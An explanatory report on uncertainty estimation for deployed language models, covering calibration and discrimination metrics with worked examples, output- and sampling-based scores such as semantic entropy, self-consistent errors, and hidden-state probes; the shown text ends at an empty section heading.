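# Uncertainty estimation for deployed language models: outputs, repeated samples and internal states

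## What an uncertainty score is and how it is judged

Uncertainty estimation for language models gives each of a model's answers an uncertainty score, a number that tracks how likely the answer is to be wrong. A confidence score is the same number reversed, so that a high value means a trustworthy answer. People who deploy language models want these scores because the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

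In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is plausible for a thesis in his field but wrong. The other two models each gave a different title, and none of the three got the title or year right. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

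The software around a model can use an answer's score to decide whether to print a warning, withhold the answer (abstention), look the matter up and try again, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues give escalation to a human operator as a main reason for wanting scores in areas such as healthcare, where errors can have serious consequences. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes one case of deferral. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, answered a legal question about domestic violence and reported 90% confidence. A calibration step lowered that to 69.6%, just under the 70.2% that the system required before answering alone, so the system deferred. The answer was wrong, and the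 system would have given it if the correction had been slightly smaller.

Newer models still need the correction. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models tested on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, reported average confidence higher than their accuracy. The gap was 10.1 percentage points even for Claude Sonnet 5, and the widest was 59.6.

### Where the scores come from

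A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the question and the answer so far. The software then takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. Random draws are why a model asked for the same person's birthday three times can give three different dates.

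The model computes those probabilities after passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The Qwen2.5 models examined in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) have between 24 and 36 layers. A twenty-token answer from a 28-layer model produces 560 hidden states, each with hundreds or thousands of entries, and a researcher has to choose which to read. Ghosh and colleagues read the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) read it at the last token of the answer.

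Three families of methods draw on this process at different points:

- Output-based methods use a single answer, and take either the probabilities of its tokens or the model's own statement of confidence. The statement requires only text; the probabilities require a provider that returns them.
- Sampling-based methods ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Text is enough for the basic versions.
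- Internal-state methods read the hidden states, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer is correct. They require access to the model's internals, which in practice usually means running the model oneself.

Access to the model often determines which uncertainty method can be used, before accuracy is considered. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are available only through interfaces that withhold both hidden states and the raw values behind the token probabilities.

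Papers classify token probabilities differently. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, call text-only access black-box, access to token probabilities gray-box, and full access white-box. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, and Vashurin and colleagues classify token probabilities as white-box. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, group them with hidden states as "latent information". This report treats them as outputs because a provider can return them with the answer without exposing anything else. Because the labels vary, a paper can report that white-box scores beat text-only ones without having used any hidden states.

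### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and falsehood

The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", from Staliūnaitė and colleagues' test data, has two defensible answers: 256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor that relied on how much repeated answers differed in meaning estimated a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer. Much of the disagreement among the answers came from the question's ambiguity.

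Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data, and more training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as an obscure birthday, and better training data or a search can reduce it. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty more finely, by what a system should do next. If the model lacks the knowledge, the system should look the answer up or abstain. If the question has several valid answers, such as the name of a desert animal, the system can give any one of them or offer a few. If the question is underspecified, the system should ask what the user meant. The researchers built 539 sets of three matched questions, one for each situation, and tested three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on them. When a question was underspecified, the models overwhelmingly picked one reading and answered it without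 asking.

A system cannot tell from a single number which of these remedies to apply, and the number may also stop tracking errors. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that scores which work well on unambiguous questions perform close to chance on ambiguous ones. Much of the published evidence comes from trivia questions with one accepted answer, but *AmbigQA*, which introduced a dataset that Staliūnaitė and colleagues use, reports ambiguity in more than half of natural queries. Results on unambiguous trivia therefore probably overstate how well the methods work.

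Falsehood is distinct from both kinds of uncertainty. A model that has learned a common mistake can assign it a high probability and repeat it every time. This is called a self-consistent error. Kalai and colleagues found something close to this when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and never the correct 1. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) objects more generally that most current scores measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, and so miss stable errors. The objection applies most strongly to sampling-based methods. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong does learn from some information about correctness, but this does not guarantee that it will catch a confident mistake on a new topic.

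The errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or that the given source does not support. Studies differ on which of the two they count.

### Judging a score: ten questions

A good confidence score is calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and it discriminates, meaning that right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

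Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Score A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Score B sorts the answers into three groups:

| Confidence under score B | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the common measure of calibration. The evaluator groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

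ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Score A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. Score B's three bins have gaps of 10, 20 and 5 points between confidence and accuracy, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10. Score A has a perfect ECE but can't be used to find the four wrong answers.

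**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under score A every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Under score B the right answer has higher confidence in 19 pairs, equal confidence in 4 and lower confidence in 1, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of B's values would not change it.

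**The Brier score** responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Score A gets 0.24 and score B gets 0.138. The Brier score also rewards honesty: as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than a best estimate. The same paper credits Murphy (1973) with splitting it into three parts:

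Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty here means the spread of outcomes, calculated as accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both scores. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. For score B it is 0.4 × 0.40² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.35² = 0.115. Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and comes to 0.013. Lower reliability values are better, despite the name, which comes from weather forecasting.

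| Measure | Better when | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | lower | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.24 | 0.138 |
| Reliability | lower | 0 | 0.013 |
| Resolution | higher | 0 | 0.115 |

Score B's poor calibration is easy to correct on these ten answers. Relabelling its three levels as 100%, 50% and 25% reduces the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.125, and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Relabelling can't improve score A's discrimination, because score A has only one level. Poor discrimination is therefore usually a more serious defect than poor calibration, provided the operator has marked answers on which to fit a correction.

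Correcting calibration can make predictions worse overall. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a popular method that sorts an image classifier's probabilities into bins and replaces each with the frequency observed in its bin. On one standard image set, the calibration part of the Brier score improved from 0.063 to 0.009 (both multiplied by 100). But the total Brier score worsened, more than doubling, and the share of misclassified images rose from 4.9% to 11.0%.

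The measures also rank scores differently for language models. Ghosh and colleagues compared scores on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. Stated confidence looked better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070, but its resolution was half as high (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). After calibration, stated confidence mostly stayed near the overall accuracy, much like score A. ECE also depends on the number of bins. For the probe in the same comparison, it fell from 0.050 with fifteen bins to 0.034 with ten.

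Two scores can have the same ECE but differ widely in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small Llama model on reading-comprehension questions. Stated confidence and sequence probability, the probability the model gave to its whole answer, had ECEs of 0.124 and 0.122, but their AUROCs were 0.573 and 0.836. The sample sizes differed, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. A score can also be underconfident and still separate right answers from wrong ones well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), one score for a DeepSeek model averaged 77.6% on a test of only 99 questions, where 90.9% of the answers were right, yet its AUROC was 0.920.

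### Error against coverage

An operator who plans to withhold doubtful answers wants to know how many wrong answers the system will still give at each level of caution. To measure this, the evaluator ranks answers from most to least confident, accepts them in that order, and plots the error rate among the accepted answers against coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

Under score B, a system that accepts only the top group covers 40% of the questions and makes no errors. Also accepting the second group raises coverage to 60% and the error rate to one in six. At full coverage the error rate is 40%. Score A provides no ranking, so the system can only pick questions at random, and its expected error rate is 40% at any coverage.

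Papers often reduce the curve to one number. One option is the area under the curve, which is lower for better scores. Another is the prediction rejection ratio, which Goloburda and colleagues use. It takes the area under a related curve, which plots answer quality against the share of answers rejected, and rescales it so that random rejection gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Two curves with equal areas can cross, so either number can hide how well a score performs at the coverage a particular operator needs.

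Every measure here also depends on a person or program marking the answers right or wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues graded the same Qwen3-14B answers to AmbigQA questions in two ways. Accuracy was 52.6% when a language model judged the answers and 33.2% with AlignScore, a stricter automatic measure of factual agreement. For example, the language model accepted "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", but AlignScore did not count it as correct.

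## Scores computed from a model's outputs and repeated answers

### Token probabilities

The cheapest uncertainty scores reuse the probabilities that a model computes while it writes. Sequence probability multiplies them together. For a question x and an answer y made of n tokens,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Software usually takes the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and the confidence score into an uncertainty score.

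Each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so long answers score low even when they are right. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use the standard length adjustment, the nth root of the sequence probability:

adjusted confidence = P(y | x)^(1/n) = exp(average log probability per token)

Length normalization can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. For example, a model might write "He was born in London." and give a probability of 0.3 to "London" and 0.99 to each of the other five tokens. The sequence probability is 0.29, close to the model's probability for the city, but the length-normalized probability is 0.81. If the model had written only "London", both numbers would have been 0.3.

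Neither version allows for differences in wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These all mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability among them, so each can look doubtful even if the model almost never names another city.

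Raw sequence probabilities also need rescaling before people can read them as percentages. Hobelsberger and colleagues cap the most extreme 2% of values in the test set and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. This makes an answer's confidence score depend on the other questions in the set, so an operator who handles one question at a time has to fix the range in advance.

Token entropy takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. At each step it is

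H = − sum over the vocabulary of p(v) × ln p(v)

and the evaluator averages it over the answer. Suppose the model chooses a token with probability 0.5. If a single rival holds the other half, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If fifty rivals hold 0.01 each, it is 2.65 nats. Sequence probability treats the two cases alike.

Token entropy rises when a model is uncertain about phrasing as well as when it is uncertain about facts. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports that this causes false alarms, mostly near the start of an answer, where many openings are possible. It also notes that a model writes a memorised false statement with low entropy, so the score misses the error. Sequence probability has the same weakness.

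### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) proposed having the model judge its own answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the procedure, in which the prompt repeats the question, gives the model's answer as a "possible answer", and offers the choices (A) true and (B) false. The confidence score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "A". Differences in wording matter less here because the verdict is a single letter. But the model evaluates the answer with the same knowledge it used to produce it, and has no other candidates to compare it with.

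In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) sample several answers, merge those that are compatible in meaning, and present the remaining ones to the model as a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as an extra option. The score is the probability of the option that contains the original answer. Removing the alternatives reduces the method to P(True). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this lowered AUROC from 0.927 to 0.832 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.930 to 0.737 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The benefit depends on the samples differing, because if they all mean the same thing, the model again sees only one candidate and "None of the above".

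To get a stated confidence, the prompt asks the model for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for how confident it is. Wang and Zhang describe variants that ask for several candidate answers with a percentage for each, or for percentages that add up to 100 across the candidates and "None of the above". These variants make it harder for the model to give a high number to the first answer it generates.

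The main defect of a model's stated confidence is overconfidence. In tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, a small Llama model stated 98.8% confidence on average for grade-school mathematics problems and got 65.1% of them right. Stated confidence can also be contradictory. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, cite earlier work in which a model gave one answer with 100% confidence and, on a second attempt, a different answer with 95%. Wang and Zhang suggest that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

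A model's choice of words, such as "probably" or "might", can indicate its uncertainty in place of a number. Tao and colleagues had a second model score the hedging in answers from 80 models to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. This score was better calibrated than stated percentages or length-adjusted sequence probability, and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. At least among small models, part of the advantage came from detecting malformed replies rather than hedging. These models often ignored the instructions, and the second model marked the resulting replies, many of which were wrong, as highly uncertain.

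A model's stated confidence is more informative when the model reasons before answering. Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned. If the model stopped early, their software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56, barely above chance, without reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%, which is still far too high.

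Longer reasoning also produced more correct answers, but this probably does not explain the gain. On the 126 fact-retrieval questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. A separate model that read only the reasoning could predict much the same confidence. Podolak and Verma infer that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to work through alternatives first. Only experiments on the model's internals can test this properly. Tao and colleagues saw a similar effect on a larger scale, with reasoning versions of models giving over 20% fewer highly overconfident answers.

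### Agreement among repeated answers

The temperature, T, controls how much a model's answers vary between random draws. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a T below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and evaluators usually score this "greedy" answer.

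The simplest agreement score is the average similarity over all pairs of samples:

agreement = average over pairs (i, j) of similarity(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Five sampled answers make ten pairs, and Hobelsberger and colleagues measure the similarity within each pair in two ways. The first method turns each answer into a vector and compares the vectors' directions. It recognizes paraphrases but can miss contradictions between similarly worded answers. The second uses a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

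Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, sorts the samples into groups before measuring anything. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p(g) × ln p(g)

In the simplest version p(g) is the share of samples in group g. Another version weights the samples by their sequence probabilities.

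Suppose a model answers ten times where Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, was born. Six answers say London in various wordings, three say Cambridge and one says Devon. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, 2.30 nats. Varied wording would lower the sequence probability of the six London answers, but semantic entropy counts them as one meaning.

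The result depends on choices unrelated to the model's knowledge. If the classifier fails to match "London" with "Walworth" and splits the six answers into four and two, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28 nats. Cao and colleagues use a looser rule that also merges answers that don't contradict each other, which lowers the number of groups. Temperature also affects the result. *HACK* (2025) compared samples from Mistral models at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, and more of the wrong answers looked certain at 0.5.

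### Errors that repeat

If all ten answers say Cambridge, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. All ten are wrong, because Babbage was born in London, but ten correct answers would get the same score.

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and fifteen further samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. As models of these kinds improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of their errors.

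They then tested four detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. They measured how well each method separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from inconsistent errors. The ranges below cover the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
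| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Length-adjusted sequence probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails partly because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. It can do worse than chance because some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain than the errors. The decline of the other three methods is more informative, because none of them measures agreement, yet all do worse on errors that the model repeats.

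Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, made a fairer comparison by keeping only questions that the model answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 on two Llama models. The remaining signal probably comes from small disagreements that passed their filter, which required high consistency across five samples.

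*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) measured how common repeated errors are under a looser definition. Among questions on which all three of a model's samples were wrong, it counted those where at least two samples agreed. For example, one model said three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. Across three sets of factual questions, repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of the all-wrong questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, Qwen repeated a wrong answer on about 28% of all questions. These shares may be somewhat high because the researchers graded answers by matching text against a list of accepted answers. A right answer missing from the list would count as an error and would probably recur.

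Darshan and colleagues had used agreement both to define these errors and to try to detect them, which made the test circular. They therefore repeated it with the two classes of error fixed, this time comparing the wording and the meaning of whole responses instead of using the rule that had sorted the errors. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but the gap in AUROC was 0.08 to 0.29, down from 0.35 to 0.46 with the circular measure.

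Rephrasing the question is another way to look for instability. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tried paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings on questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had got wrong. For 36% of the errors, none of ten paraphrases produced a right answer or an admission of doubt. These errors differ slightly from self-consistent ones, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time.

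When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, and nearly all of the difference moved into a class for expressed uncertainty. A question entered that class if the model expressed doubt in response to any one of the tested prompts, so a system that asks only once would catch fewer errors. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining errors, though the rate varied widely between detectors.

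The proportion of stable errors depends heavily on the questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, persist across prompts, while a medical test produces many more errors that look like random guesses. On TruthfulQA, four output and sampling scores were all statistically related to whether the answer was consistent, but none was significantly related to whether it was correct.

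Different models seldom repeat the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model can therefore provide information that more samples from the first cannot. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) applies this when only text is available, by checking the first model's answers against those of a verifier model.

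### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement between answers can also wrongly suggest an error. Goloburda and colleagues give the question "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that knows the subject might answer Royalists five times and Parliamentarians five times. The semantic entropy is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although every answer is right. The model also divides its probability between the two names, which lowers the sequence probability of each.

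Goloburda and colleagues used their matched questions to measure how much worse sixteen scores perform when a question allows several right answers. They tested five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1. Semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking, fell from 0.589 on questions with one right answer to 0.429 on questions with several. Sequence probability fell from 0.580 to 0.417, and stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262.

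Underspecified questions instead lowered the uncertainty scores, since a model that settles on one reading can give the same answer every time. Ambiguity can raise the uncertainty score of a good answer or lower that of an unjustified one, so an operator can't correct for it by moving the threshold in one direction.

### CoCoA: combining probability with agreement

CoCoA, short for Confidence–Consistency Aggregation, comes from Vashurin and co-workers (2025). In the version that Hobelsberger and colleagues implement, the score for an answer y is a product:

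CoCoA uncertainty = [−ln P(y | x)] × [average over samples of (1 − similarity between y and the sample)]

An entailment classifier measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. CoCoA scores one particular answer, whereas semantic entropy describes the whole set of samples. In the first Babbage example, suppose the system is about to return "London" and the model gave that answer a probability of 0.5. The first factor is then 0.69. Four of the ten samples disagree with the answer, so the second factor is 0.4 and the score is 0.28. Only one sample agrees with "Devon", so its second factor would be 0.9, and its first factor would probably be larger too.

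The product is high only when both factors are high. This keeps the score low for a well-supported answer whose unusual wording gives it a low probability, but either factor can cancel the other. If all ten samples give Cambridge as the answer, the second factor is 0 and so is the score, however low the answer's probability. Like agreement scores, CoCoA is therefore weak at detecting self-consistent errors. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two factors instead. That rule withholds more answers, and when the samples are unanimous it depends only on sequence probability, which also detected self-consistent errors poorly in Tan and colleagues' tests. On mathematics problems, the product performed worse than sequence probability alone, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.838.

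### When samples are calibrated and when outputs are not enough

Ordinary training on text minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative log probability of each next token. It does not explicitly require the frequency of a model's answers to match their accuracy, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why calibration over meanings can appear anyway. They sample many answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% confidence, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

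Suppose it is right only 60% of the time. One could then multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by eᵗ, for some number t, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The average loss on these questions would change by

ln(0.3 + 0.7eᵗ) − 0.6t

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a slightly negative t reduces the loss. The best t lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.02 nats per question. The slope at t = 0 is zero only when confidence equals accuracy.

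Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general statement: a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this type, with t depending on the confidence level, would reduce its loss. The theorem holds for any model, any rule for grouping answers and any distribution of questions. Extending it to real models takes further assumptions:

- Pretraining has already made every improvement of this kind that is easy for the model to learn.
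- The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. The researchers prove only a weaker result, that a small circuit could carry out the adjustment if it had the model's confidence at each step.
- The questions resemble the training data.

The researchers tested the predictions that follow from these assumptions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only pretraining, should be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all were, whatever their size. Post-training that rewards preferred answers breaks the link to cross-entropy loss. Among three related Mistral models, the one trained on preferences was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning should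 also disrupt calibration, because the model can't predict its final answer before working it out. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

Reasoning made stated confidence more informative in Podolak and Verma's tests, but it makes the share of agreeing samples a worse estimate of accuracy. Results on post-training also conflict. Tao and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models had better calibration and discrimination than their base versions. But they scored single answers to multiple-choice questions, a format that base models probably follow less well, and did not examine the distribution of repeated answers.

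The theory describes base models at temperature 1, whereas most deployed models have had post-training and often run at lower temperatures. Lowering the temperature can by itself make a calibrated model look certain. Suppose a calibrated model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the first a probability of 0.9, so that one such answer in ten is wrong. At temperature 1, fifteen samples all give that answer 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, its probability rises to 0.988, and all fifteen samples give it 83% of the time. Some of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted at temperature 0.5 may therefore reflect uncertainty hidden by the low temperature. Sampling at temperature 1 would reveal that uncertainty, but would not help with wrong answers to which the model gives a probability near 1.

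If a model produces the same pattern of probabilities for two questions but answers one correctly and the other incorrectly, any score calculated from that pattern alone gives both answers the same value. More samples only estimate the pattern more precisely. Liew and colleagues define a stubborn error as a wrong answer whose output probabilities hardly change when they add small disturbances to the input. Well-learned facts meet the same stability condition, so output probability and entropy cannot separate them from stubborn errors. Similarly, an even split between two right answers has the same entropy as an even split between a right answer and a wrong one, which helps to explain the near-chance results that Tomov and colleagues obtained on ambiguous questions.

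The limit applies only if the score uses nothing except the pattern of probabilities. A search result, a second model or the hidden states can add information. In principle, P(True) and stated confidence are also exempt, because they come from asking the model a further question, and it may respond differently to two answers it gave with equal certainty. In Tan and colleagues' tests, P(True) separated right answers from self-consistent errors better than semantic entropy did in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, though its AUROC never exceeded 0.75.

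## Scores read from a model's hidden states

A score computed from a model's outputs usually uses one probability per token, or only the words. The hidden states that produce those outputs contain far more numbers, so they may hold information that such a score leaves out. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *INSIDE* that a model inevitably loses information about meaning when it converts its states into tokens.

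Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give a reason to expect a model's hidden states to contain information about truth. A writer who has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that people once believed this, while one who has written "The Earth orbits the sun" may go on to discuss the other planets. A model that predicts these continuations well therefore needs some internal record of whether the first statement was true.

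A language model may write a falsehood even when its later hidden states would indicate that the statement is false, because it commits to one token at a time. Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the opening "Pluto is the smallest", and it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system". This is false, since Pluto is one of the two largest dwarf planets, but few true endings remain after "smallest". Sampling a token at random can also leave few true continuations. A wrong ending can also be more probable than any single right ending when there are many right ones.

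None of this explains how a probe could use hidden states to detect a falsehood that the model learned as fact. Yet in Tan and colleagues' tests, probes detected self-consistent errors much better than semantic entropy did. Either the hidden states contain more information than the argument predicts, or the probes relied on other cues.

### Building a probe

1. The model answers several thousand questions, and the software saves its hidden states. Some programs for running models quickly do not return these states, so *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) passes each finished question and answer through the model a second time to collect them.
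2. A grader, usually a program, marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
3. The researcher divides the questions into training, validation and test sets, keeping all answers to one question in the same set. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, sampled 32 answers to each question, so splitting by answer would have tested the probe on questions it had already met.
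4. The software fits a probe for each candidate layer and token position, and the researcher keeps the one that does best on the validation set.
5. The researcher measures that probe's AUROC on the test set.

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the hidden state. If h is the hidden state, w the weights and b a constant, the estimated probability that the answer is right is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

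The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the hidden state has only three entries and, partway through training, w = (1.5, 2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.2. For an answer with h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2),

w·h + b = 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.6, so p = 0.65

For another answer with h = (−0.4, −0.9, 0.6), the total is −2.3 and p is 0.09.

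If the first answer was wrong, training should lower its score. The software subtracts from each weight a small multiple of (p − label) times the matching entry of h, and treats b as a weight whose entry is always 1. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become (1.45, 2.03, 0.42), b becomes −0.26 and p falls to 0.60. The software repeats these adjustments over all the training answers until the average loss stops falling. It usually also penalizes large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in the training set.

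A small neural network can use combinations of hidden-state entries that a linear probe can't. In Bhandari and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, networks beat the best linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC. This advantage is not reliable on new questions. When they applied the TriviaQA probes for a Qwen model to PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure entities, all three linear probes did better than the network.

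The best layer also varies. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from the 20th of 32 layers in Meta's OPT-6.7B and the 16th of 32 in Llama 2 7B. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) read hidden states after the answer in Qwen3 models with 28 to 64 layers. The best layer was typically 7 to 9 layers from the end in the smallest and largest models and 11 from the end in the middle one. The last layers can be worse because they mainly serve to predict the next token. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that the next token in a long answer often has more to do with grammar than with uncertainty about the answer.

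Trying many layers makes a good result by chance more likely. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained its medical probes on randomly shuffled labels, which should give an AUROC of about 0.5. The average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer in one of the sixteen tests reached 0.622. A researcher who uses the test set to pick the layer can report a chance result this large as a finding.

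### Before, during or after the answer

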